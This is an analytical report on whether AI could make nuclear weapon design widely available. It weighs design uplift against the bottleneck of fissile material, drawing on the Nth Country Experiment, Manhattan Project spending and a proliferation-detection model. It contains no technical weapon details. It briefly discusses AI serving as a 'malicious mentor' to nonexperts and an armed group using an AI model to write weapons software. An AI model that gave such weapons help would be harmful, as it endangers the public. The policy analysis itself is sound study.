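# Could AI suddenly make nuclear weapon design widely available?

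## What would it mean for AI to suddenly enable nuclear weapon design?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that lack them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Efforts to keep that number down have focused on what governments can guard or monitor, especially nuclear materials and the specialised equipment for producing them. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have added a newer worry that software available to millions of people might, with little warning, start to provide the knowledge needed to design a weapon.

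AI companies and arms-control specialists are already acting on this worry. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that Google's main AI laboratory was looking for nuclear experts to help it curb dangerous misuse. In April, more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological risks. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes that meeting and cites recent research warning that AI may eventually help would-be proliferators overcome the obstacles to a bomb. Diplomats have moved more slowly. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final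 draft document. None of this establishes how large the danger is, since a company may hire physicists purely as a precaution.

Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that most people who hear "AI" and "nuclear weapons" together think first of machines deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Presidents Biden and Xi addressed that danger in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 dealt with the same area. This report is about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to those who don't have them, rather than what existing nuclear powers do with their arsenals.

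### Known weapons in new hands

Worries about advanced AI and weapons also take more than one form. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of problems from a February 2025 paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. One problem on the list is the "wonder weapon", a decisive new capability that gives the first country to hold it a large military advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back. Another problem is the "empowered nonexpert", an untrained person who develops a dangerous weapon with step-by-step guidance from AI acting as a "malicious mentor".

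These two fears differ in who gains what. A wonder weapon is new, and it is worth most while a single leading state has it. A nonexpert would gain the ability to design a nuclear weapon, which others have had for decades, and the harm grows with the number of people who gain it. A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warns that progress on one of the five problems may worsen another. Keeping the best models secret, for instance, would deny them to amateurs but leave whoever holds them further ahead.

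This report concerns the spread of a known weapon, which the United States first built in 1945, to nonexperts and to states seeking their first bomb. Such a state is not quite a nonexpert, since it employs trained physicists, and the weapon it wants is not new. Mitre's testimony settles little about the nuclear case, because his example of a nonexpert's weapon is malicious software, and he acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one.

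### What a weapon takes, and who might want one

A nuclear weapon requires a design, fissile material and manufacture. Design capability is the ability to specify a device that competent experts would expect to work. Fissile material means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of them. Manufacture means turning the design and the material into a weapon. It requires workshops and tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice that written instructions do not fully convey.

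Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters in biology. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments give it too much weight. Among other cases, it cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One man's chemistry is quite different from a nuclear programme, so applying the argument to nuclear weapons would require further evidence.

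Two recent publications agree that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck for a group outside government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reach this view because they judge that such a group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon but could build a crude device using information that is already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reaches the same view. The Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the workshops from which both publications come, so this is closer to one expert consultation than to two independent findings.

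How hard the requirements are to meet depends on the actor. An individual working alone starts with none of them. An armed group has money, members and perhaps territory, and at least one has used AI to develop weapons. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) points to an account by the AI company Anthropic of a cell in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile programmes. Its members used Anthropic's Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once with a separate job for each. This is good evidence that an armed group can replace scarce technical staff with AI. However, the work was software for non-nuclear weapons, and writing software does not give a group plutonium.

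A ready-made design would make the most difference to an actor with fissile material and workshops but no designers, which is an unusual combination. A threshold state, which has fissile material or could soon produce it but has no nuclear weapon, can put its own scientists on the design problem. A nuclear-armed state already has designs, though it may well use AI to improve its arsenal.

### The same actor, with AI and without

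Whether AI matters to any of these actors depends on uplift, which is how much further an actor gets with an AI system than with existing tools such as a search engine. Suppose a physics graduate would take ten months to solve a hard technical problem using a library and the internet, but nine months if she also had an AI system. The uplift is one month, however impressive the system's answers look. If she could solve the problem only with the AI system, the uplift is the whole solution.

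The comparison has to be between what the same person can do with the model and with the tools already available, and it is easy to get wrong. Explaining nuclear fission correctly shows that a model has knowledge, but a person could get the same explanation from a textbook. The baseline also changes whenever a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, because that model becomes one of the existing tools that the next model has to improve on. In the workshops behind Case Lackner and Kara's paper, some experts pointed out that rapidly sifting large amounts of data was not unique to the newest models, so the extra uplift from those models was uncertain.

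Developers look for such dangers by red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. Many also run classifiers, AI systems that in this case sort conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Both methods need someone who can recognise a dangerous answer, but much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret. The Frontier Model Forum names this secrecy as an obstacle for private companies, which cannot easily design a good test or set a sensible threshold without that knowledge. In the United States, their natural partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

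### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training software gives the model fragments from an enormous body of text and has it predict what comes next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over a vast number of repetitions, the model acquires much of what the text contains, including a lot of published science, without anyone writing physics or grammar into the parameters by hand.

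The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and a program checks each attempt against the known answer or runs the code to see whether it works. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends on success rather than on resemblance to existing text, the model can in principle learn to solve problems whose solutions were not in its training text.

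A growing share of AI's gains comes from training after the initial stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of this year's international scientific report on AI safety. Scientists found the most progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation. They also found that performance was uneven, with models that excel at complex work failing to count objects. A leap in one subject is therefore weak evidence of a leap in another. It is even weaker evidence of a leap in bomb design, where a company has no straightforward way to check the answer.

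### Two meanings of "sudden"

People who fear a sudden breakthrough may have either of two events in mind. One is a capability jump, in which AI systems improve much more than the earlier trend predicted for that date. The other is a surprise, in which the officials, companies and inspectors who ought to respond did not expect the new capability, whether or not the trend has changed.

AI can suddenly become able to do a project even when its abilities improve steadily. Researchers often track AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Suppose the horizon is one working day and doubles every six months, and a project requires five days of unaided work. After a year the horizon is four days, and someone who tries the project with AI fails. Six months later the horizon is eight days,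 and the same attempt succeeds.

In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute, 2025), the defence analyst Iskander Rehman recalls several advances that surprised outsiders. Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957, and the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek did so more recently, though presumably neither surprised the engineers who built them. When the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first nuclear device, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington did not believe it until they saw further intelligence. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect an AI breakthrough. He is writing about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, but the same is true of a narrower skill such as weapon design, because a model that acquires it releases no debris for aircraft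 to collect.

A jump can also come without a surprise. A developer might find in its own tests that a new model far exceeds the trend, inform the government and keep the model in-house. Anthropic took a comparable precaution in April 2026, when it restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Whether or not that model broke a trend, its developer knew about the ability before the public could use it. Herzog and colleagues observe that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond, so a model may surprise a government even when its developer already knows what it can do.

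Fear of a sudden jump often rests on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Rehman doubts that rival powers could tell when such a loop had properly begun. He also cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a society. So even if AI suddenly provided the knowledge, the consequences could still take a long time to follow.

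### From a capable model to a weapon

For an AI-enabled weapon to exist, several things have to be true together. A model must gain design capability (C). An actor who wants a weapon must gain access to that model (A). The actor must have fissile material (M), and must be able to build the device (B). The probability of all four is a product:

P(weapon) = P(C) × P(A given C) × P(M given C and A) × P(B given C, A and M)

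An example with invented numbers, not estimates, shows how this works. If an armed group's chance of a capable model is 0.9, of access 0.8, of material 0.01 and of successful construction 0.3, the product is 0.00216, or about one in 460. If the capable model were certain, the product would rise only to about one in 420. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, which here is the 0.01 for material. That factor is itself a product of several probabilities, because nuclear sites have layered protection, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a series of independent barriers, all of which an intruder has to overcome.

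A jump in AI capability can still matter a good deal in relative terms. If it raised the chance of a capable model from 0.1 to 0.9, the group's overall chance would grow ninefold, from about one in 4,200 to one in 460. People will be alarmed if they are told only about the ninefold rise and reassured if they are told only the final figure.

The result is very different for a threshold state that already holds material. If the probability is 1 for material and 0.7 for construction, and the other factors stay the same, the product is about one half. AI may not be responsible for most of that. If the state's own physicists would have given it a 45 per cent chance anyway, AI raises the chance by about five percentage points, in addition to any time it saves.

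The small probability calculated for the armed group may be too low, partly because the chances multiplied to produce it are linked. A model good enough to design a weapon would probably be good at much else, and Mitre notes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as explain them, may lower the barriers to execution. Raising the chance of a capable model while holding the chances of material and construction at today's values may therefore underestimate the product.

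The formula also describes only a single actor. If 100 groups each had an independent one-in-460 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about one in five. Real groups' chances would not be independent, because the groups would be after the same guarded stocks, and nearly everyone who could download a capable model has no prospect of obtaining material. Counting everyone with access to the model would therefore badly overstate the danger. A better estimate would count only actors with some route to material and consider how much a design would add for each of them.

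## How much of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon lies in the design?

The value of a ready-made design depends on how hard it is for people to produce one themselves. The United States government tested this in 1964, when Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Livermore called this the Nth Country Experiment. Intelligence analysts had long wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country" because nobody knew how many more would follow.

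### Three physicists and a library

Much of the public record of the experiment comes from documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington. Livermore began the experiment with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory, so Dobson and Selden finished the work. Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, a few of which would give a small nation real weight in its foreign relations.

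The physicists could read anything in the open literature and had unclassified computing and technical support. They had security clearances, because US law treats a nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, but they had to keep away from other people's secrets. A committee at the laboratory monitored them and communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's summary report, explained that the laboratory feared leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

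Livermore expected the project to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, about two and a half years after they began. A State Department official described them as working part-time, and they spent three person-years on it in total.

The physicists acknowledged that they could have finished much sooner if they had chosen the simpler uranium type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima. They chose the plutonium type dropped on Nagasaki because they thought it had more potential for later development and found it a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results. Three person-years is therefore probably more than a hurried country would need for its first design.

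In April 1967 the team submitted the design to a "hypothetical test", since nobody was going to build it. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore. As Dobson remembered it, Frank told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Their report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the parts.

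Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The Department of Energy removed the main conclusions, the bibliography and nearly all of the design from the documents before releasing them. That leaves Frank's statement that the experiment succeeded, a State Department notice to the same effect and the memories of two participants. However, Dobson and Selden spent months presenting their work at Los Alamos, the CIA and other agencies. Their audiences included people well able to spot a bad design, and no objection from them has become public.

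The physicists didn't obtain any plutonium, shape a component or assemble anything, so the experiment left those steps untested. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not, and had two more decades of publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics to draw on. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Their ability limits what the result can tell us about a lone amateur. It matters less for governments, because a quarter of American physics PhDs is a lot of people, and many countries could find three of similar ability.

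The result also applies only to a first-generation fission bomb. Dobson and Selden considered their design credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, without one. So "design capability" can mean something quite different for a country that wants any bomb than for one that wants a modern arsenal.

About a decade later, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper describing a bomb design he had put together from published sources, and the press made him briefly famous. The paper is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a student can do what Livermore's physicists did. Phillips's supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him a top grade, but a student can earn one for understanding the physics without supplying enough detail for anyone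 to build from. Marking coursework is also different from assessing a design against a laboratory's own working designs, as Frank and his colleagues did. The Phillips paper does support the more modest claim that the relevant literature was easy to find.

These results set a high baseline for uplift. If three good physicists could design a bomb in the 1960s with a library and a slow computer, an AI system that helps three good physicists do so today saves them time but doesn't give them an ability they lacked. The uplift would be far larger for someone who could never have done the physics, but that person is also the least likely to have the other things a weapon requires.

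### Where the money went

In the physicists' report, C. R. Henry estimated what their imaginary country would have to spend on a complex that could make several weapons a year. He found that producing the plutonium would be the major expense. A typical estimate for the production facilities was $60 million in the prices of the time. Running them would cost about $10 million a year and take several hundred people, whereas the design had taken three person-years.

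Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear bombs, shows a similar imbalance. The percentages below come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2013 essay *The price of the Manhattan Project*, which breaks down the spending by site. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* contains the same spending figures, which go back to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

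| Site or purpose | Spending to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, the design laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

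About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce fissile material, and 4 per cent on Los Alamos. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945. He testified that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but also none "if there had been only scientists."

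The 80 per cent figure needs care because it describes a rich country in a hurry. The United States built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, as well as the plutonium works at Hanford. A country that used only one route would spend less. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant rather than operations, and Wellerstein takes this to mean that the Americans were building a system for producing weapons, which required much more than making three bombs would have. Money is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because even a cheap step can delay an expensive project if only a few people know how to do it.

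Timing is better evidence of this than cost. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the United States used its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, because it couldn't have produced enough enriched uranium for another bomb before January 1946. The design was finished by August 1945, but the best-funded weapons programme in the world was still short of enriched uranium.

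Germany's wartime failure fits the same pattern. The German scientists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but Wellerstein judges that their understanding was not too far off. They never came close to turning it into industrial production, and he thinks this mattered far more than whether Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, fully understood chain reactions.

### What blueprints leave out

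Several physicists on the Manhattan Project expected design to be the easy part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. This account comes from *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article in which the Edinburgh researchers Mackenzie and Spinardi summarised their work.

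*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the idea that a bomb is essentially a piece of information. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which appears in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files, while tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it. If weapon design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and the designers retire without training successors, the ability to design weapons disappears with them. A later generation could recover it only by going through something like the original process of invention. They argue that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in this qualified sense.

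Whether the hard part of weapon design has been written down matters for AI, because language models learn mainly from text. If it hasn't, a model could train on everything published about the subject and still lack what a designer knows.

The Soviet bomb is one piece of evidence for the argument. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the device that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They were excellent physicists and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also began by trying to copy the device, and several of its scientists had worked on the original, but it too took longer than the Manhattan Project, and its bomb came out significantly different.

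These cases don't isolate the difficulty of the design. Stalin's programme also had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, which Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge required a massive effort. A country might take four years to get from a stolen blueprint to a first explosion because the plutonium was late, because the blueprint was hard to use, or both, and the number of years doesn't show which.

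Livermore's early history is a cleaner comparison, since the laboratory could draw on everything Los Alamos had written down and didn't have to build an industry first. Its first two test devices failed, and one didn't even bring down the tower it stood on. This was partly because Livermore wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and was trying new materials and techniques. A more cautious team that copied an existing bomb might have done better.

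MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By then these laboratories simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers were emphatic that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis reports that the national laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. These people were refining an advanced arsenal, though, so the ten-year figure is weak evidence of how long it takes to learn enough for a first bomb.

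Pakistan is perhaps the most instructive case for AI-supplied designs, because it may have received a design and the material together. According to news reports, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's development of its own bomb, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build one. If he is right, a design might not save much time even for a country that already has the material. But he relies on press accounts of a secret transfer, and nobody outside Pakistan can say with confidence what its scientists would have done without the Chinese documents.

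Libya also received design documents, through the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but it built no weapon and gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. Khan had apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in Libya could have used one. He points out that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, also bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in his forces could operate. The Libyan case clearly shows that having a design isn't enough, but not which missing ingredient mattered most, because the country was short of both fissile material and experienced people, and its government then chose to stop.

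### Do the Nth Country results refute the tacit knowledge argument?

Dobson and Selden's success seems, at first sight, to show that weapon design doesn't require skills that pass only from person to person. They had never worked under a weapons designer, and Livermore took care to keep them from getting hints even from a colleague's facial expression. If design did require such skills, they should have failed, or at least produced something that an experienced designer would recognise as naive.

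One reply is that Livermore's postdoctoral researchers brought a different kind of tacit knowledge. Livermore selected them for a demonstrated ability to do independent research, which people acquire by doing research under someone who already has it. Dennis makes a similar point about the first atomic scientists, who had no experience of bombs but a great deal of experience in experimental physics and chemistry. Many of the Americans had also grown up building radios. This reply seems right, but it weakens the original argument. Any good physics department teaches these skills, so they will not disappear when the last weapons designers die, and most states that might want a bomb have such a department or can send students to one.

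The two bodies of evidence also concern different stages of the work. Livermore's physicists produced only a set of documents, whereas the Soviet and British programmes had to produce an explosion. Much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is needed between those stages, to make real components behave as the drawings require. Frank judged the design a success, but he doubted the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could be passed to another country on a few pieces of paper. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people felt knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

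The tacit knowledge argument is convincing about building and refining a weapon, but rather weak about specifying a crude first design. Mackenzie and Spinardi nearly concede this, writing that nothing in their research rules out somebody putting together a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts, as they think South Africa did to some extent. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it is likely to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

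The need for personal skill can also fall over time. When biologists first used PCR, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today they buy a machine. Dennis uses this example to show that equipment can replace skill, so that a newcomer needs only to learn to use the equipment. He doesn't claim that this has happened in bomb-making, but it does mean that a future programme may need less personal skill than past ones did, even without AI.

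### A barrier that policy did not create

The historical record supports the Frontier Model Forum's judgment of January 2026 that material, rather than knowledge, is the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. The Forum says AI developers will find it harder to identify particular pieces of dangerous knowledge in the nuclear case than in biology or chemistry. It therefore suggests that stress-testing the physical and computer security of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than concentrating on what AI models can do.

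This judgment is weaker evidence about weapon design than it may appear. The workshops behind it covered the theft of civilian material and the sabotage of civilian facilities, partly because the experts couldn't make much progress on weapons development without classified information. They therefore did not study how much a better design would help someone who already had material. The judgment also applies to malicious actors who must get past a facility's guards, not to a government that owns the facility. It is well supported for malicious actors, since the money and waiting time that the Manhattan Project required suggest the same thing.

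The world is lucky to have this barrier, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom calls this case "easy nukes". No such device is possible, but nobody could have been sure of that before doing the physics.

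Governments in that world couldn't have locked up the glass and batteries, so they could only have tried to keep the method secret, which would have been a poor defence. Wellerstein notes that physicists all over the world understood the basic ideas of nuclear chain reactions well before Hiroshima. Livermore's physicists later worked out the much harder design that the real world requires in three person-years. Somebody would have found the easy method, and a few of the many people who learned of it would have used it.

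The real world is safer than Bostrom's because bombs need fissile material, which doesn't occur naturally in a ready-to-use form and takes large industrial plants to produce. Treaties, inspections and armed guards all depend on this, because it leaves governments with a small number of places to watch. Governments have used this advantage fairly well, though they didn't create it. A sudden improvement in AI's knowledge of weapon design would therefore not by itself bring about Bostrom's world, since someone with a perfect design would still need the material. Whether AI could make the material easier to produce or steal is a separate question.

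This is only partly reassuring, because the difficulty of producing fissile material doesn't prevent someone from using material that already exists. Once a state or group has enough of it, the only remaining obstacles are the difficulty of designing and building the weapon and whatever other governments do in time.

### Whose programme would get shorter?

A weapons programme can work on its design while it produces its material, and can build the weapon only when it has both. If D is the time for design, M the time for material and B the time for construction, the total time T is

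T = max(D, M) + B

where max(D, M) means the longer of the two. The numbers in what follows are invented, apart from a design time that resembles the Nth Country Experiment's. Suppose that design takes 2.5 years, material 8 years and construction 1 year. The programme takes 8 + 1 = 9 years. Now suppose that an AI system supplies a sound design on the first day. The material still takes 8 years and construction still takes 1, so the programme still takes 9 years. The AI has saved the salaries of a few physicists.

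Now suppose that the same country already has its material. The programme takes 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 years without AI and 1 year with it. The AI system therefore shortens the programme by more than two-thirds, although it made no difference in the first case.

In general, an instant design saves time only if designing the weapon would have taken longer than obtaining the material, and it saves the difference. A country 1.5 years away from having enough material would save one year, finishing its programme in 2.5 years instead of 3.5.

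Design errors can delay a programme even when material is the slowest step. Suppose the country with the 9-year programme finds out at the end that its weapon doesn't work, then spends 1.5 years correcting the design and another year rebuilding the weapon, for a total of 11.5 years. An AI system that got the design right at the start would have saved 2.5 years. Since Dennis expects inexperienced programmes to fail more often, this could be a common way for AI to help a state that is starting from nothing. It would only help if the fault lay in the design rather than the workmanship.

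Assuming that construction takes one year is also optimistic for people who have never built a weapon. If it takes five years, an instant design shortens the second country's programme only from 7.5 years to 5. On Dennis's reading, Pakistan's experience would be roughly like this. Stronger evidence that manufacture depends on tacit knowledge would suggest that a design can eliminate a smaller share of the work.

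A jump in design capability would therefore make no difference to the many people with no prospect of obtaining fissile material, or to an armed group until it obtains some. A state would usually have years to design a bomb while it built its first enrichment plant, and could usually spare about three good physicists for the work.

A threshold state would save more time, up to the full design time, but only if it hasn't already done the work. A government that has quietly kept a design team busy while its plants were running would save little. One that held back, perhaps because it feared that inspectors or foreign spies would discover such a team, could use AI to complete the design quickly when it changed its mind. Other governments would then have less time to respond with diplomacy or sanctions. Dennis regards that time as one of the main benefits of slowing a programme down, so losing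 two years could matter a good deal even if the state could always have built a bomb eventually.

A group that had stolen enough material but had nobody able to design a weapon would gain the most, in relative terms, from a ready design. The material's owners would be looking for it, so the group could hardly count on two and a half undisturbed years for research. A ready design might then determine whether the group could attempt a weapon at all. Selden, who knew the design work firsthand, thought decades later that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. An AI-supplied design would reduce how technically savvy the group had to be, but it would still need people who could work with dangerous materials and build the device while in hiding.

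## Could AI also weaken the barriers of material, manufacture and detection?

The calculations so far are reassuring only if AI speeds up design and nothing else. The same progress might also help a state produce fissile material, manufacture parts or hide the programme from inspectors. This possibility is the most serious objection to the view that scarce material makes a jump in design capability harmless.

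The invented nine-year programme from the previous section spent 2.5 years on design and 8 on material, in parallel, and then 1 on construction. An instant design saved it no time, but if AI halved the time for material, the programme would take five years. AI help with material would therefore save more time than help with design. If AI cut the time for material to 1.5 years, the programme would take 3.5 years and design would become the slower step, so an instant design would then save a further year.

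### Would skill at science carry over to making the material?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think AI might weaken these barriers too. They argue that AI companies train their models to be good at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because customers in many industries pay for those skills, and a would-be proliferator can use the same models. They also expect AI to combine with advanced manufacturing, so that a state could make some of the parts it now has to import. That would weaken export controls, which only work on goods that cross a border.

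This explains well why a commercial model would know a lot of relevant science, but less well how a state would get from that knowledge to a working plant. Allison and Herzog discuss a 2025 argument by A. H. Montgomery that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, because complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions have slowed such programmes before. They reply that AI is already in general use, so states will probably have people who know how to work with it, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. The analogy is rather weak, because a hobbyist can crash a cheap drone, fix it and try again the same afternoon, while plutonium production can't be learned through such quick trial and error.

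Specialists are similarly divided. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 of them for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. The interviewees included the director of Livermore and a former head of the NNSA. Several had serious concerns that AI and advanced manufacturing together could make weapons-usable material easier to obtain, especially in secret. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues add that if more people could produce the material, investigators might find it harder to trace a bomb's source after an explosion.

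The interviews are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how large it is or when it might arrive. NTI's study reports a range of opinions, not a consensus, and doesn't count how many people held each. It was also designed to cover combinations of new technologies rather than how much AI might help actors with little capability of their own.

### A race between hiding and finding

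Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of what might happen if proliferators and the people trying to detect them both had better technology. On one side they put technologies that enable proliferation, such as AI, simulation software and advanced manufacturing. On the other they put technologies that help to detect it, such as satellites, sensors and software for analysing trade data. They give each side a score and call the difference the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

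RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is the proliferators' ability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the international community's ability to detect them. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. When the index is positive, proliferators have the advantage.

The proliferators' score follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. It rises quickly at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling, here set at 120:

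P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, depends on how fast AI improves. The ceiling represents the limits that physics and the supply of material would impose no matter how good AI became.

The detectors' score rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four points in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and its discovery led to broader powers for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network later led to better analysis of trade and shipping data.

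A formula then converts the index into a chance of detection, which drops sharply as proliferators overtake detectors but never falls below 10 per cent. Detectors find a secret programme about 98 per cent of the time when proliferators are ten points behind, and only about 12 per cent of the time when proliferators are ten points ahead. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how long the proliferators lead.

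Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Since about 90 per cent of attempts escape detection while proliferators lead, the expected number of undetected attempts, R, is roughly

R ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × Y = 0.045Y

where Y is the number of years in the lead. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). In the slowest scenario, proliferators overtake after 6.3 years and lead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade. R is then about 0.17, and the chance is 16 per cent.

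The model has three speeds of AI progress, with capabilities doubling about every three years under "Limited AI", every 25 months under "Disruptive AI" and every seven months under "Transformative AI". Allison and Herzog also tested a detection "moonshot", with three larger upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and opportunism, in which the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its usual level once proliferators are far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The overtaking times for the two faster scenarios follow from the model's equations.

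| Speed of AI progress | Proliferators overtake, without the moonshot | Ordinary detection | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Year 6.3 | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | Year 4.4 | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | Year 1.1 | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Faster AI progress alone roughly doubles the risk, from 16 to 33 per cent. The risk reaches 76 per cent only when opportunism is added to the fastest progress. Better detection almost eliminates the risk when AI improves slowly but reduces it much less when AI improves quickly. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would gain more from controlling the technology itself, or from reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

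### Which of these numbers rest on evidence?

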